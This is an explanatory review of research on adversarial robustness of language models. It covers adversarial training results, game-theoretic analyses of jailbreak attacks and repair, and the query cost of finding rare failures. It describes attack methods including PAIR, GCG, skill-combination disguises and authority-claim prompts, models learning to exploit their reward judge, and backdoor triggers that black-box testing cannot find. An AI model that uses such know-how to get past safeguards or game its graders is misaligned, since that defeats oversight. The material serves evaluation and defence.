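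Some other models lost more usefulness. AdvGame reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, but the model also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (69.9 per cent, down from 98.8). It answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (88.0 per cent, up from 84.4). With MAGIC, the larger Qwen2.5-14B became much safer, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1 to 31.0 per cent.

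Self-RedTeam shows the same trade-off within one experiment. Training without examples of ordinary helpful answers reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2 to 27.2 per cent, but it also reduced the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Adding such examples raised the win rate to 38.1 per cent, but the attack success rate rose to 37.2 per cent.

Jaques reports up to 95 per cent fewer harmful outputs. That figure matches one of the best results, in which Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate on plainly worded harmful requests fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. The average improvement across nine measures of how well models refuse harmful prompts was between 33 and 45 per cent, depending on the model.

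Attackers who adapt to the trained model are a harder test. In an attack called PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt based on the target's replies. In AdvGame's tests, PAIR succeeded on 45.0 per cent of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 7.2 per cent after training. GCG's success rate fell only from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. This is expected, because AdvGame trains against natural-language attacks and GCG's strings need not be readable.

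Attacks were even harder to stop in longer conversations. In *MAGIC*, an automated attacker tried ten approaches to each harmful request over several turns. At least one approach worked for 94.9 per cent of requests before training and still worked for 85.4 per cent afterwards.

### What the attacker adds to training

An attacker that learns seems to make the defender better. When AdvGame kept the attacker from improving, the trained Qwen model's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6 per cent instead of 8.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when only the attacker learned. It used one tactic for 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent when both sides learned.

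In *MAGIC*, the main benefit of training against an attacker was fewer unnecessary refusals. A defender trained without an attacker failed on 12.7 per cent of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8 per cent for full MAGIC, but it answered only 49.6 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 96.8 per cent. Safety is therefore easy to achieve in practice, as in the proofs, when the model is allowed to refuse. The attacker is useful partly because it makes the defender learn when not to refuse.

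### When the judge is wrong

Both safety theorems concern what the judge counts as safe. If the judge gives its highest score to a harmful reply, a defender at equilibrium may produce that reply every time.

Liu and colleagues offer good evidence that Self-RedTeam did more than teach the model to score well with its training judge. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, results improved on 8 of 11 safety measures, although the original judge, WildGuard, still scored many of the tests. Attack success also fell in tests scored by other judges. *MAGIC* used Qwen3Guard as the judge in training and in most of its safety tests, so its results with GPT-4o as judge are more convincing. In those results, PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4 to 25.3 per cent, a smaller improvement than many of the others.

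AdvGame shows that a judge's rewards can be misleading. When the judge scored replies separately instead of comparing them, the training rewards looked better, but the trained model failed on 30.8 per cent of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.5 per cent when the judge compared replies. The developers suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

### Attackers who combine disguises

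Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, reach a result much less favourable to defenders. In their game, the attacker hides a harmful aim by combining skills such as metaphor, role play and poetry. The defender divides a limited amount of effort, c, among all pairs of an aim and a skill combination. The effort assigned to a pair equals the chance of catching that attack, up to a maximum of 1. The attacker knows where the defence is weakest and attacks there.

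Suppose that effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other. The defender must then cover every combination equally, because the attacker would use whichever one it neglected. If there are N combinations, the defender's best plan is to spend all its effort on the most common aim, which gives a chance of c/N of catching an attack with that aim. If a share p of attacks have that aim, the attacker's overall success rate is

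1 − p × c/N.

For example, take ten skills, five equally common aims and c = 5. An attacker who uses one skill at a time has ten choices and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Using two skills at a time gives 45 combinations and a success rate of 97.8 per cent, and using three gives 120 combinations and a rate of 99.2 per cent. In its summary for the ICML 2026 conference, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* concludes that attackers can often create far more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor.

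This doesn't contradict the safety theorems, which assume that choosing the best reply to every prompt takes the defender no effort. Wu and colleagues' defender has a limited amount of effort and cannot refuse everything. Their result also depends heavily on assuming that protection doesn't carry over between combinations. If it carried over completely, the defender in the example could put one unit of effort into each aim and catch every attack.

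Real defences are somewhere in between. AdvGame's large improvement against PAIR suggests protection carries over quite well between attacks written in ordinary language, but the GCG result and MAGIC's long conversations suggest it has limits. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, attacks became more successful when the attacker had more skills to choose from or combined two of them. The formula also treats every attack that gets past the defender as a complete success, although an elaborate disguise may make the answer less useful to the attacker. Wu and colleagues allow for this in a more realistic version of the game.

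They also propose a defence in which the defender sometimes appears to accept a harmful request but returns something harmless and uninformative. The attacker concludes that the request's disguise works and keeps using it, so the defender only has to guard against one combination for each aim. In the example, this reduces the attacker's success rate from 90 per cent to zero. The defence substantially weakened attacks on every model in their experiments, but it should work less well against testers who can tell a useless answer from a real one.

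### How close can training get to zero?

The safety theorems are compatible with the claim that language models can always fail. At *MAGIC*'s equilibrium, every reply with positive probability must be safe. An ordinary language model gives even harmful replies some probability, so it can't reach that equilibrium. Training can bring it closer by making harmful replies rarer, but the model can still produce them.

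Common training methods are also designed to stop short of the end point. All three penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, partly to keep its text readable. With this penalty, even perfect training leaves some probability on every reply the original model might have given.

We can work out how much for AdvGame. Suppose the judge prefers a safe reply to a harmful one with probability q. Under AdvGame's assumptions, ideal training multiplies the odds of the safe reply by

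(q/(1 − q))<sup>1/β</sup>,

where β is the strength of the penalty. AdvGame sets β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Suppose that the original model gives these two replies equally often and never gives any other.

- If the judge prefers the safe reply 99 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour become 99<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 10<sup>20</sup> to 1.
- If the judge prefers it only 60 per cent of the time, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model still gives the harmful reply 1.7 per cent of the time.
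- If the judge wrongly prefers the harmful reply 60 per cent of the time, the trained model gives it 98.3 per cent of the time.

A clear and correct judge can therefore make failures so rare that no tester would see one by repeating the prompt. Failures may remain on prompts where the judge is unsure or wrong. They may also remain on prompts that training never reaches, because training corrects failures only on the prompts its attacker sends, whereas the theorems cover every prompt. A tester might find these failures with, for instance, long prompts of the kind Wolf and colleagues studied.

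A developer can make some replies impossible by having the model always choose the most probable next token. Ordinary language models can then, in principle, reach the equilibrium. But if this rule selects a harmful reply for some prompt, the model will give that reply every time, so a tester who finds the prompt needs to send it only once.

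## If each failure is repaired once found, does the tester run out?

In the game with repairs, the tester wins by finding a new failure in every round. How long the tester can keep doing so depends mainly on how much each repair fixes. If a model has a million failing prompts and each repair fixes one of them, the tester can continue for a million rounds. If each repair fixes half of those left, the failures run out after about twenty rounds.

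### The mistake game

Nick Littlestone studied a simple version of this game in 1988, in work on online learning, where examples arrive one at a time. Some rule sorts requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. The learner, who represents both the model and its developer, has a list of possible rules but doesn't know which is correct. In each round the adversary chooses a request, the learner predicts "answer" or "refuse", and the adversary reveals the right label. The adversary tries to cause as many wrong predictions as possible, but all its labels together must fit at least one rule on the list.

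The number of mistakes the adversary can force depends on how deep a certain kind of tree can be built from the rules. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) defines a Littlestone tree as a complete binary tree with an item at each branching point. Here each item is a request, and its two branches stand for the labels "answer" and "refuse". Every path down from the top must fit some rule on the list. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the depth of the deepest such tree.

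An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes from any deterministic learner. The adversary asks about the request at the top, declares whichever label the learner didn't predict, and follows that branch to the next request. The learner is wrong at every step, and some rule on the list fits all the labels. A learner who predicts at random may do better, but an adversary who picks each branch by coin toss still causes d/2 mistakes on average.

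An optimal learner makes at most d mistakes. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes Littlestone's method. The learner keeps all the rules that fit the labels so far. When a new request arrives, it splits these rules into those that answer the request and those that refuse it, and predicts the label of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, only the other group remains, and its dimension must be lower than that of the full set before the split. Otherwise each group would have a tree as deep as the full set's, and joining the two trees under the new request would make a deeper one. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension zero, the remaining rules agree on every request, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

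For example, suppose every request has a danger score from 1 to 1,023, and the model should refuse all requests that score at least t. The threshold t is a whole number from 1 (refuse everything) to 1,024 (refuse nothing), so there are 1,024 possible rules. The adversary first asks about a request that scores 512. If the learner predicts "refuse", the adversary replies that the model should have answered, so t is between 513 and 1,024. If the learner predicts "answer", the adversary replies that the model should have refused, so t is between 1 and 512. Either way, 512 rules remain, and the adversary next asks about a request that splits those in half. Only one rule is left after ten halvings, so the adversary forces ten mistakes. It can't force more, because a learner who always sides with the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with every mistake. The Littlestone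 dimension is therefore 10.

A learner who repairs as little as possible does far worse. Suppose it starts by answering everything and, after each mistake, lowers its threshold just enough to refuse the request that went wrong. If the model should refuse everything, the adversary can ask about scores of 1,023, 1,022, 1,021 and so on, and cause 1,023 mistakes. Both learners see the correct label after every mistake, but the earlier learner infers much more from each one.

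Refusing everything doesn't help in this game, because an unnecessary refusal is also a mistake. In practice the judge chooses a rule before testing starts, so a learner may face an easy one. But for any deterministic learner, at least one fixed threshold lets a tester force all ten mistakes. The limit of d mistakes also depends on correct labels, because a single wrong label from the judge can eliminate the correct rule.

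### When the mistakes never stop

If scores and thresholds can be any positive whole number, d is infinite, because the adversary can begin a binary search over as many thresholds as it likes. Yet the adversary can't force mistakes forever. The learner can answer every request until the adversary declares that it should have refused one. If that request scores n, only n thresholds remain, and the learner makes at most log<sub>2</sub> n further mistakes. The adversary can force a thousand more by starting with a score of 2<sup>1000</sup>, but whatever score it chooses limits the number of mistakes that follow.

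With thresholds anywhere on a continuous scale, the adversary never runs out, because there is always another score between any two and it can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range. Bousquet and colleagues, who analyse the contest between learner and adversary as a Gale–Stewart game, give this as an example of a class of rules with an infinite Littlestone tree. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) states the general result that some learner can keep its mistakes finite, whatever the adversary does, exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. The paper also proves that learnability in this sense is undecidable, so no general method can always determine from a description of the rules whether the tester will run out.

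A deployed model's tree is finite, because its maximum prompt length allows only finitely many prompts. But d can still be enormous. If every way of labelling the prompts is a possible rule, the label of one prompt gives no information about any other, and d equals the number of prompts. For the ten-piece prompts counted earlier, that is about 10<sup>47</sup> mistakes. The learner in the threshold game could limit its mistakes to ten because its rules had so much structure.

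Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally serious. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) studies learners that see random examples and make mistakes of differing severity. In one example, a case of type k appears with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>, and the right answer is either 0 or 2<sup>2k+1</sup>. However many cases the learner has seen, infinitely many types remain unseen, and it can only guess their answers. For each unseen type, the guess has at least an even chance of adding 2<sup>k</sup> or more to the learner's expected loss. The expected loss is therefore infinite, even if the learner's mistakes keep getting rarer. A developer with a falling failure rate could be in the same position if the rarest failures are also by far the worst.

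### Can anyone predict the number of mistakes?

Spelda and Stritecky use mistake bounds to argue that nobody can predict how well a model's safety training will hold. They treat each safe response as a rule about which tokens belong to it, and the model as a learner that predicts whether each next token belongs to the safest response it could give. The model's worst-case number of mistakes is then at least the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses.

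That dimension is hard to calculate. Spelda and Stritecky cite proofs that, under assumptions common in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can calculate it for every set of rules, or even estimate it to within a constant factor. They conclude that developers can't predict a model's mistakes. They also argue that attackers can't predictably cause those mistakes, because attackers can't calculate the dimension either. They call this "safety symmetry".

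The hardness results show only that some sets of rules defeat every fast method. The dimension of the threshold rules took just a few lines to work out. An upper limit is also easy to calculate, because the majority method never makes more mistakes than log<sub>2</sub> of the number of rules. For a million safe responses, the dimension is therefore at most 19, though this limit can be a poor estimate. Even the exact dimension would only tell a developer the fewest mistakes to expect in the worst case, because a real model is unlikely to be an optimal learner.

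Attackers don't need to know the dimension. GCG, for example, never calculates a mistake bound. Developers can also estimate how often a model fails by testing it, without knowing the largest number of mistakes somebody could force. Spelda and Stritecky identify an obstacle to one kind of guarantee, but predicting a model's behaviour doesn't generally require that guarantee.

### Repairing a million attacks one by one

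Majumdar and Chavan begin with a developer who may learn nothing from a failure except how to repair that one. They suppose that there are N possible attacks and that three conditions hold:

- In every round, testing finds each open attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- The developer repairs every attack that testing finds before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

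A given attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

N(1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>.

This approaches zero as t grows, so the tester eventually runs out with probability 1. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the first condition holds after every possible history.

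The developer can be 1 − δ sure of having repaired every failure after ln(N/δ)/ε rounds. With a million attacks, ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 1,682 rounds. If ε is 10<sup>−9</sup>, the developer needs about 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> rounds, which would take more than 500 years at one round per second.

The number of attacks, N, has little direct effect on how many rounds the developer needs, but it limits how large ε can be. With ε at 0.01, going from a million attacks to a trillion raises the number of rounds only from 1,682 to 3,063. But if testing can find only one attack per round, the chances of finding the different attacks add up to at most 1, so with a million open attacks they can't all exceed one in a million. With ε at one in a million, the formula gives about 17 million rounds. To have ε = 0.01 at the start with a million attacks, testing has to find an average of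 at least 10,000 of them in the first round.

Repairs that cover many attacks at once make a much bigger difference. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who tries one of the N attacks at random in each round. If every repair fixes only that attack, the expected number of rounds is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

or about 14.4 million for a million attacks. If the attacks instead fall into 1,000 groups of equal size and each repair fixes a whole group, we replace N with 1,000 and get about 7,500 rounds. As in the threshold game, the developer's progress depends on how much a single failure reveals about the others.

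### How realistic are the three conditions?

The condition on discovery is probably the hardest to meet. If a planted backdoor's trigger is one particular sequence of ten word-pieces and the tester guesses at random, ε is about 10<sup>−47</sup>. Automated testers can also neglect whole classes of attack, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that testing eventually finds an attack if the chances of discovering it in each round sum to infinity, even if those chances fall toward zero. Suppose the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The attack remains undiscovered after n rounds with probability 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the attack is never discovered with probability 1/2. A company that gradually reduces its testing for one kind of attack may therefore never find it, even if it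 never stops testing completely.

Combining automated tests, human testers and user reports helps, because each method can find attacks that the others miss. Incident reports count as discoveries, but by the time one arrives, the attack has already worked on somebody.

The second condition can be weaker too. If each discovery leads to a successful repair with probability r, then εr replaces ε, so a developer whose repairs work half the time needs about twice as many rounds. It is harder to define "repaired" for a model that samples its replies. Majumdar and Chavan suggest counting an attack as repaired when its chance of success is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1 per cent, a repaired attack could still succeed just under 1 per cent of the time, and a persistent tester would very probably get it to work again within a few hundred tries.

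Even small lapses in the third condition prevent full coverage. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each repaired attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reopening in each round. With a million attacks, the number open settles at about 9,900, where as many reopen each round as testing finds. This is a serious concern for language models because, as Majumdar and Chavan point out, further training can weaken earlier safety training.

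They suggest keeping a growing list of known attacks and a second list of harmless prompts. Every update must block everything on the first list and nothing on the second, so a filter that blocks everything would fail. They built a small version of this check with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The check can catch an update that undoes an earlier repair, but only for the recorded wording of an attack, so an attacker who paraphrases may still get through.

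### Attacks that arrive faster than repairs

The argument also requires a finite, fixed set of attacks. But developers keep making new attacks possible by giving models new tools and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once). Majumdar and Chavan prove that even then, every attack is eventually repaired for good with probability 1, provided that once an attack becomes possible, the chance that testing finds it never falls below some fixed level above zero. That level can differ between attacks.

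However, the developer may never have all attacks closed at once. Suppose ten new attacks become possible each round, testing finds each open attack with probability 0.01 per round, and the developer repairs every attack found. The number of open attacks settles at around 1,000, where the developer repairs an average of ten per round, as many as appear. Each attack is eventually repaired, after about 100 rounds on average. But if testing finds attacks independently of one another, it finds none in only about one round in 23,000.

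Continual repair is also consistent with Vassilev's claim that every fixed defence misses some attack, because on an infinite attack surface each version of the defence can miss a different attack.

A tester may give up before running out of failures if searching costs more than it brings in. Majumdar and Chavan model a race in which an attacker and a defender look for the same vulnerability. The defender finds vulnerabilities at rate m and, if the attacker finds one first, repairs the damage at rate μ. The attacker stops searching when m × μ is at least vr/c, where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is how productive the search is, and c is the cost of each unit of effort.

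In their illustration, v is 4 and r and c are both 1. If m and μ are also 1, the attacker's best plan succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both rates, the attacker does best by not searching. These values don't come from real attacks, and the result concerns attackers who want a profit, so it is less relevant to testers whose job is to find failures.

### Repairs that reach only nearby prompts

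*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study how far a repair extends beyond the prompt that led to it. Each prompt is a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. After each round, the developer trains the model on the tester's prompts and on variations of them. The model is then safe on every prompt within a fixed distance of a training prompt. We can call this distance the reach of a repair. The tester wins if the share of prompts that the repairs don't cover stays above a chosen level for a chosen number of rounds.

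Each side creates prompts only by transforming ones it already has. Wang and colleagues model these transformations as a group, a collection of changes that we can combine and undo, such as rotations of a wheel.

Their simplest case puts the prompts on a circle with a circumference of 1. The tester starts at 0 and moves 1/p of the way round in each round, so it has p different prompts. The developer can shift known prompts by multiples of 1/q. The critical reach is

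gcd(p, q)/(pq),

where gcd(p, q) is the largest whole number that divides both p and q. The distance between a shifted training prompt and one of the tester's prompts is always a multiple of this number. If the reach is smaller, a shifted prompt therefore protects one of the tester's prompts only by landing exactly on it.

If p = 5 and q = 3, the tester's prompts are at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and the critical reach is 1/15, or about 0.067. With a smaller reach, the developer's shifts are useless and the tester gets five failures. If the reach is 0.08 and the developer can apply one shift per round to any number of prompts, the tester gets only three. After two rounds the developer has seen 0 and 1/5. Shifting both by 2/3 gives 2/3 and 13/15, which are within reach of the tester's prompts at 3/5 and 4/5, each 1/15 away. This leaves only 2/5 for the tester's third failure.

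A small change in q can greatly change how many failures the tester finds. Let p be 100 and the reach 0.00005, and let the developer apply all its shifts in every round. If q is 100, the shifts land exactly on the tester's prompts, and the tester runs out after one failure. If q is 99, the shifts never land close enough to another of the tester's prompts, and the tester finds 100 failures.

The circle makes the developer's job look easier than it is. The tester follows a predictable path and has only p prompts, so it runs out within p rounds. Even a cleverer tester would run out on a circle, because each failing prompt must be at least the reach away from every earlier prompt. With a reach of 0.08, the circle has room for only twelve such prompts.

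Higher-dimensional spaces have far more room. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, ten evenly spaced positions along each side give 10<sup>10</sup> points, none of them within 0.1 of another. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions. Real prompts probably occupy a small part of that space, but the game could still be practically endless if each repair covers only a small area around the failure it fixes.

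Wang and colleagues also measured how far real repairs extend. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 47 jailbreak prompts, then tested each model on 2,999 others. Each model replied ten times to each test prompt, and another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. In all three families, the refusal rate after training depended strongly on how close a prompt was to the nearest training prompt. The training hadn't simply made the models less capable or more likely to refuse everything, since their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 2 percentage points and they refused at most one in thirty harmless prompts.

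This is good evidence that light fine-tuning on a few prompts gives local protection, at least in small models. It doesn't support the sharp boundary in the circle game, because refusal rates changed gradually with distance in the best-fitting curve. More extensive training may also extend protection further, as AdvGame's results against PAIR suggest.

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether rewriting a prompt resembles a group transformation, using 13 kinds of rewriting, such as asking for the answer in a certain format. Scaling and shifting the model's internal representation of the original prompt accounted for roughly 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in the representations of the rewritten prompts. Undoing a rewrite corresponded to nearly the opposite shift.

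The match was worse for rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Applying rot13 twice restores the original text, so the fitted transformation should also undo itself when applied twice. It scored about 0.52 on a measure where 1 would mean perfect cancellation. The group model therefore approximates some rewrites reasonably well and others poorly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed benchmark can't distinguish a real repair from a memorised answer. After a repair, the tester should try new variations of the failing prompt, ideally ones the developer is unlikely to have generated.

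### Superhuman Go programs

Go is convenient for testing repeated repair because the rules determine who wins, so there is no judge to mislead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program running at superhuman strength. The adversary isn't good at Go in the ordinary sense. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The weakness also persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

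Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries overcame all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the ring trick.

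The failures were therefore closely related, but the repairs didn't cover them all. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, each repair blocked some attacks in a group but not others. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where protection depended on how far a prompt was from the training prompts.

This doesn't mean that a Go program must always have a weakness. Under rules that forbid repeated positions, Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so backward induction shows that at least one colour has a strategy that never loses. An adversary playing the other colour could never beat a program that played this strategy. KataGo's developers can't compute it, and the experiments cover too few rounds of repair to show whether continued training would eventually get close enough to it to stop adversaries from winning.

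## How many queries does it take to find a rare failure, and does adapting help?

Developers can repair only the failures that testers find. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the number of repair rounds depended on the chance of finding each failure. That chance depends on how rare the failure is and how much testers learn from each reply about where to look next.

### Random queries

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that one query, drawn by a fixed procedure, produces a failure. One query misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

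1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose the tester wants to miss with probability at most η. Since 1 − p is never more than e<sup>−p</sup>, the chance of n misses is at most e<sup>−pn</sup>, so it is enough to make

ln(1/η)/p

queries. This is very close to the smallest number that works. For p = 0.001 and η = 5 per cent, the formula gives 2,996 queries, and the exact answer is 2,995.

| Failure rate | Average queries to the first failure | Queries for a 95 per cent chance of a failure |
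|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | 2,996 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion |

Three billion queries take 95 years at one query per second. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> as out of reach for plain sampling, but notes that heavy use can make events this rare certain to happen eventually. If users send a billion prompts a day of the kind the tester samples, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. A tester with a million queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. The tester also can't tell how rare such a failure is, because rates of 10<sup>−10</sup> and 10<sup>−20</sup> both show up as zero, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

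Avoiding repeats helps when there are few prompts. With five random queries among the eight prompts, allowing repeats lowers the chance of finding the failure from 62.5 to 48.7 per cent. A real model accepts so many prompts that repeats hardly matter.

A better source of prompts matters much more. If one source has a failure rate 100 times higher than another, the tester needs about a hundredth as many queries. Adapting can help the tester find such a source, but only if the replies show which prompts bring the model closer to failing.

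### When near misses look different

Suppose a model accepts strings of 20 bits and fails on exactly one of the 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible strings. If the tester learns only whether the model fails on each string tried, the search can take 1,048,576 queries, just as searching the eight prompts could take eight.

Suppose each reply also reveals how many bits match the failing string. The tester starts with any string and changes one bit at a time. The number of matches rises if the new bit is right and falls if the old one was. After the first query and 19 changes, the tester knows 19 bits and can work out the last from the total. The next query produces the failure, so the tester needs at most 21 queries.

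If the failing string is 1011, for example, the tester might try 0000 (one match), 1000 (two), 1100 (one) and 1010 (three). The first three bits must be 101, and they account for all three matches in 1010, so its last bit is wrong and the fifth query is 1011.

The model has one failing string in both cases, so the failure rate for random queries is the same. Adapting helps when the replies show how close a query is to that string. Real attacks often have some information of this kind. GCG looks for strings that make a harmful reply more probable, so it can measure progress while the model still refuses. PAIR gets hints from the wording of the replies. A well-hidden trigger gives no such hints, because a prompt with nine of the ten right word-pieces gets the same reply as a prompt with none.

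*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates the probability of a rare failure by setting a series of score levels and multiplying the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If a tenth of the inputs at each level reach the next, nine levels correspond to a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>. A thousand samples per level would make 9,000, instead of the billions needed for direct sampling. But the method requires a score that rises as inputs get closer to the failure, and yes-or-no replies about the 20-bit string don't provide one.

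### When similar prompts get similar replies

Smooth behaviour also makes failures easier to find. Suppose similar prompts lie close together, as in Wang and colleagues' game. Suppose also that a judge scores each reply's harm from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a failure. The score is Lipschitz with constant L if moving a distance r from any prompt changes it by at most L × r.

Suppose L is 4 and a prompt scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above the threshold. Every prompt within 0.3/4 = 0.075 of it then scores at least 0.5. If the space is a square with sides of 1, the tester can divide it into 100 cells with sides of 0.1 and try the centre of each. Every point is within 0.071 of a centre, so the tester is certain to find this failure. If the prompt scored 0.51 instead, only prompts within 0.0025 of it would be certain to fail, and the grid could easily miss them.

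There are 10<sup>d</sup> cells in d dimensions, so high dimensions are as much of a problem for this tester as they were for a developer making local repairs. For d = 10, even ten billion cells are too coarse for the example, because each cell's corners are 0.158 from its centre.

Adapting can save the tester some queries. A prompt that scores 0.1 is 0.4 below the threshold, so with L = 4 no prompt within 0.1 of it can fail, and the tester can skip that area. But if most prompts score 0.49, each query rules out only a tiny area.

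### A map of failures in two dimensions

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, searched for failures on a two-dimensional grid. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt asks for something, from a plain request to a metaphor, and the other measures how much authority the writer claims, from none to an administrator's. A language model assigns each prompt to one of 25 × 25 = 625 cells. The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps the prompt with the most harmful reply in each cell and alters the kept prompts to create new ones. Two judge models score the replies for ten kinds of harm, and a cell counts as failing if its worst score is above 0.5.

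The table shows the results after 15,000 queries per method.

| Model | Cells MAP-Elites filled | Failing cells, MAP-Elites | Failing cells, PAIR | Failing cells, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (93.9%) | 291 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64.3%) | 73 | 3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are not failure rates. Each cell keeps only its worst prompt, so one failure is enough to mark the whole cell.

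Adapting clearly helped the tester find a wider variety of failures. It probably mattered less for finding the first one, at least on Llama-3-8B, where random prompts reached only 33 cells but caused failures in 30 of them. For GPT-5-Mini, no method produced a score above 0.50. The scoring may partly explain this, because it appears to weight the judges' votes and their confidence equally, so the score can't go above 0.5 if both judges always vote "safe".

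Munshi and colleagues also tested five other models with 3,000 queries each and found failing cells in all of them, from an average of 71 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 146 for Mistral Large 3. They list twelve cells where all five models failed, so a tester could reasonably start with prompts that worked on another model.

The failure landscape is described as smooth, but the maps also show abrupt jumps. Llama-3-8B has narrow safe bands at certain levels of claimed authority, and small changes to a prompt can switch GPT-OSS-20B between safe and harmful replies. These jumps are evidence against the smoothness that a grid search needs. The maps also cover only two dimensions, indirectness and claimed authority, so they leave out a lot. Two prompts can match on both but ask for completely different things.

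### Can a smooth defence remove a region of failures?

Munshi and colleagues argue that no continuous defence can remove such regions. The defence rewrites prompts before the model reads them. It leaves safe prompts unchanged, and it never makes two prompts more than K times as far apart as they were. Take an unsafe prompt at distance r from the nearest safe ones, which score almost 0.5. The rewritten prompt stays within K × r of them, so its harm score is at least

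0.5 − L × K × r.

This minimum is below 0.5, so it allows the defence to make the prompt safe. For Llama-3-8B, the estimates are 6.75 for L and between 13 and 23 for K across three defences. With distance measured on the grid, the minimum reaches zero within 0.006 of the safe region, which is less than the 0.04 width of one cell. Harm scores can't be negative, so the absence of violations of the bound in the experiments means very little.

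A second condition would guarantee that a region survives. The region's smallest margin above the threshold must be larger than ℓ × (K + 1), where ℓ measures how fast the harm score changes along the defence's path. The paper estimates the margin at 0.375 but doesn't estimate ℓ, which would have to be at least 250 times smaller than L for these defences to meet the condition.

In the experiments, 76.5 per cent of the cells that failed without a defence still failed with a filter for unnatural text, 70.0 per cent with paraphrasing, and 27.3 per cent with a rewriter that follows a set of principles.

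### Failures with no pattern

Adapting doesn't help if the failures have no pattern. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves this with a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a pseudo-random set of trigger inputs. A function h gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves when that number is below ε. The function is a polynomial with m random coefficients, so its values at any m inputs are independent.

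As with the eight prompts, an adaptive plan amounts to a fixed list of queries. Each query finds a failure with probability ε, so m queries succeed with probability at most mε. With 10<sup>5</sup> queries and ε = 10<sup>−6</sup>, this bound is 10 per cent, and the exact probability is 9.5 per cent, the same as for independent random queries. The model needs 100,000 coefficients for this, which is few compared with the billions of weights in a language model.

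Srivastava also derives a bound on how badly an adaptive tester must misjudge the risk. Suppose a trigger input causes a loss of 1 and other inputs cause none. Then for some model, the tester's expected error is at least

(ε/4) × (1 − mε).

In the example, the bound is only about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> because the triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. If the tester finds nothing and reports a risk of zero, the report is typically wrong by only about one in a million. The bound therefore doesn't show that a large risk can go unseen. Srivastava acknowledges this and explains that a large gap requires someone in deployment to know something the tester doesn't.

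### Failures that are rare in testing but common in use

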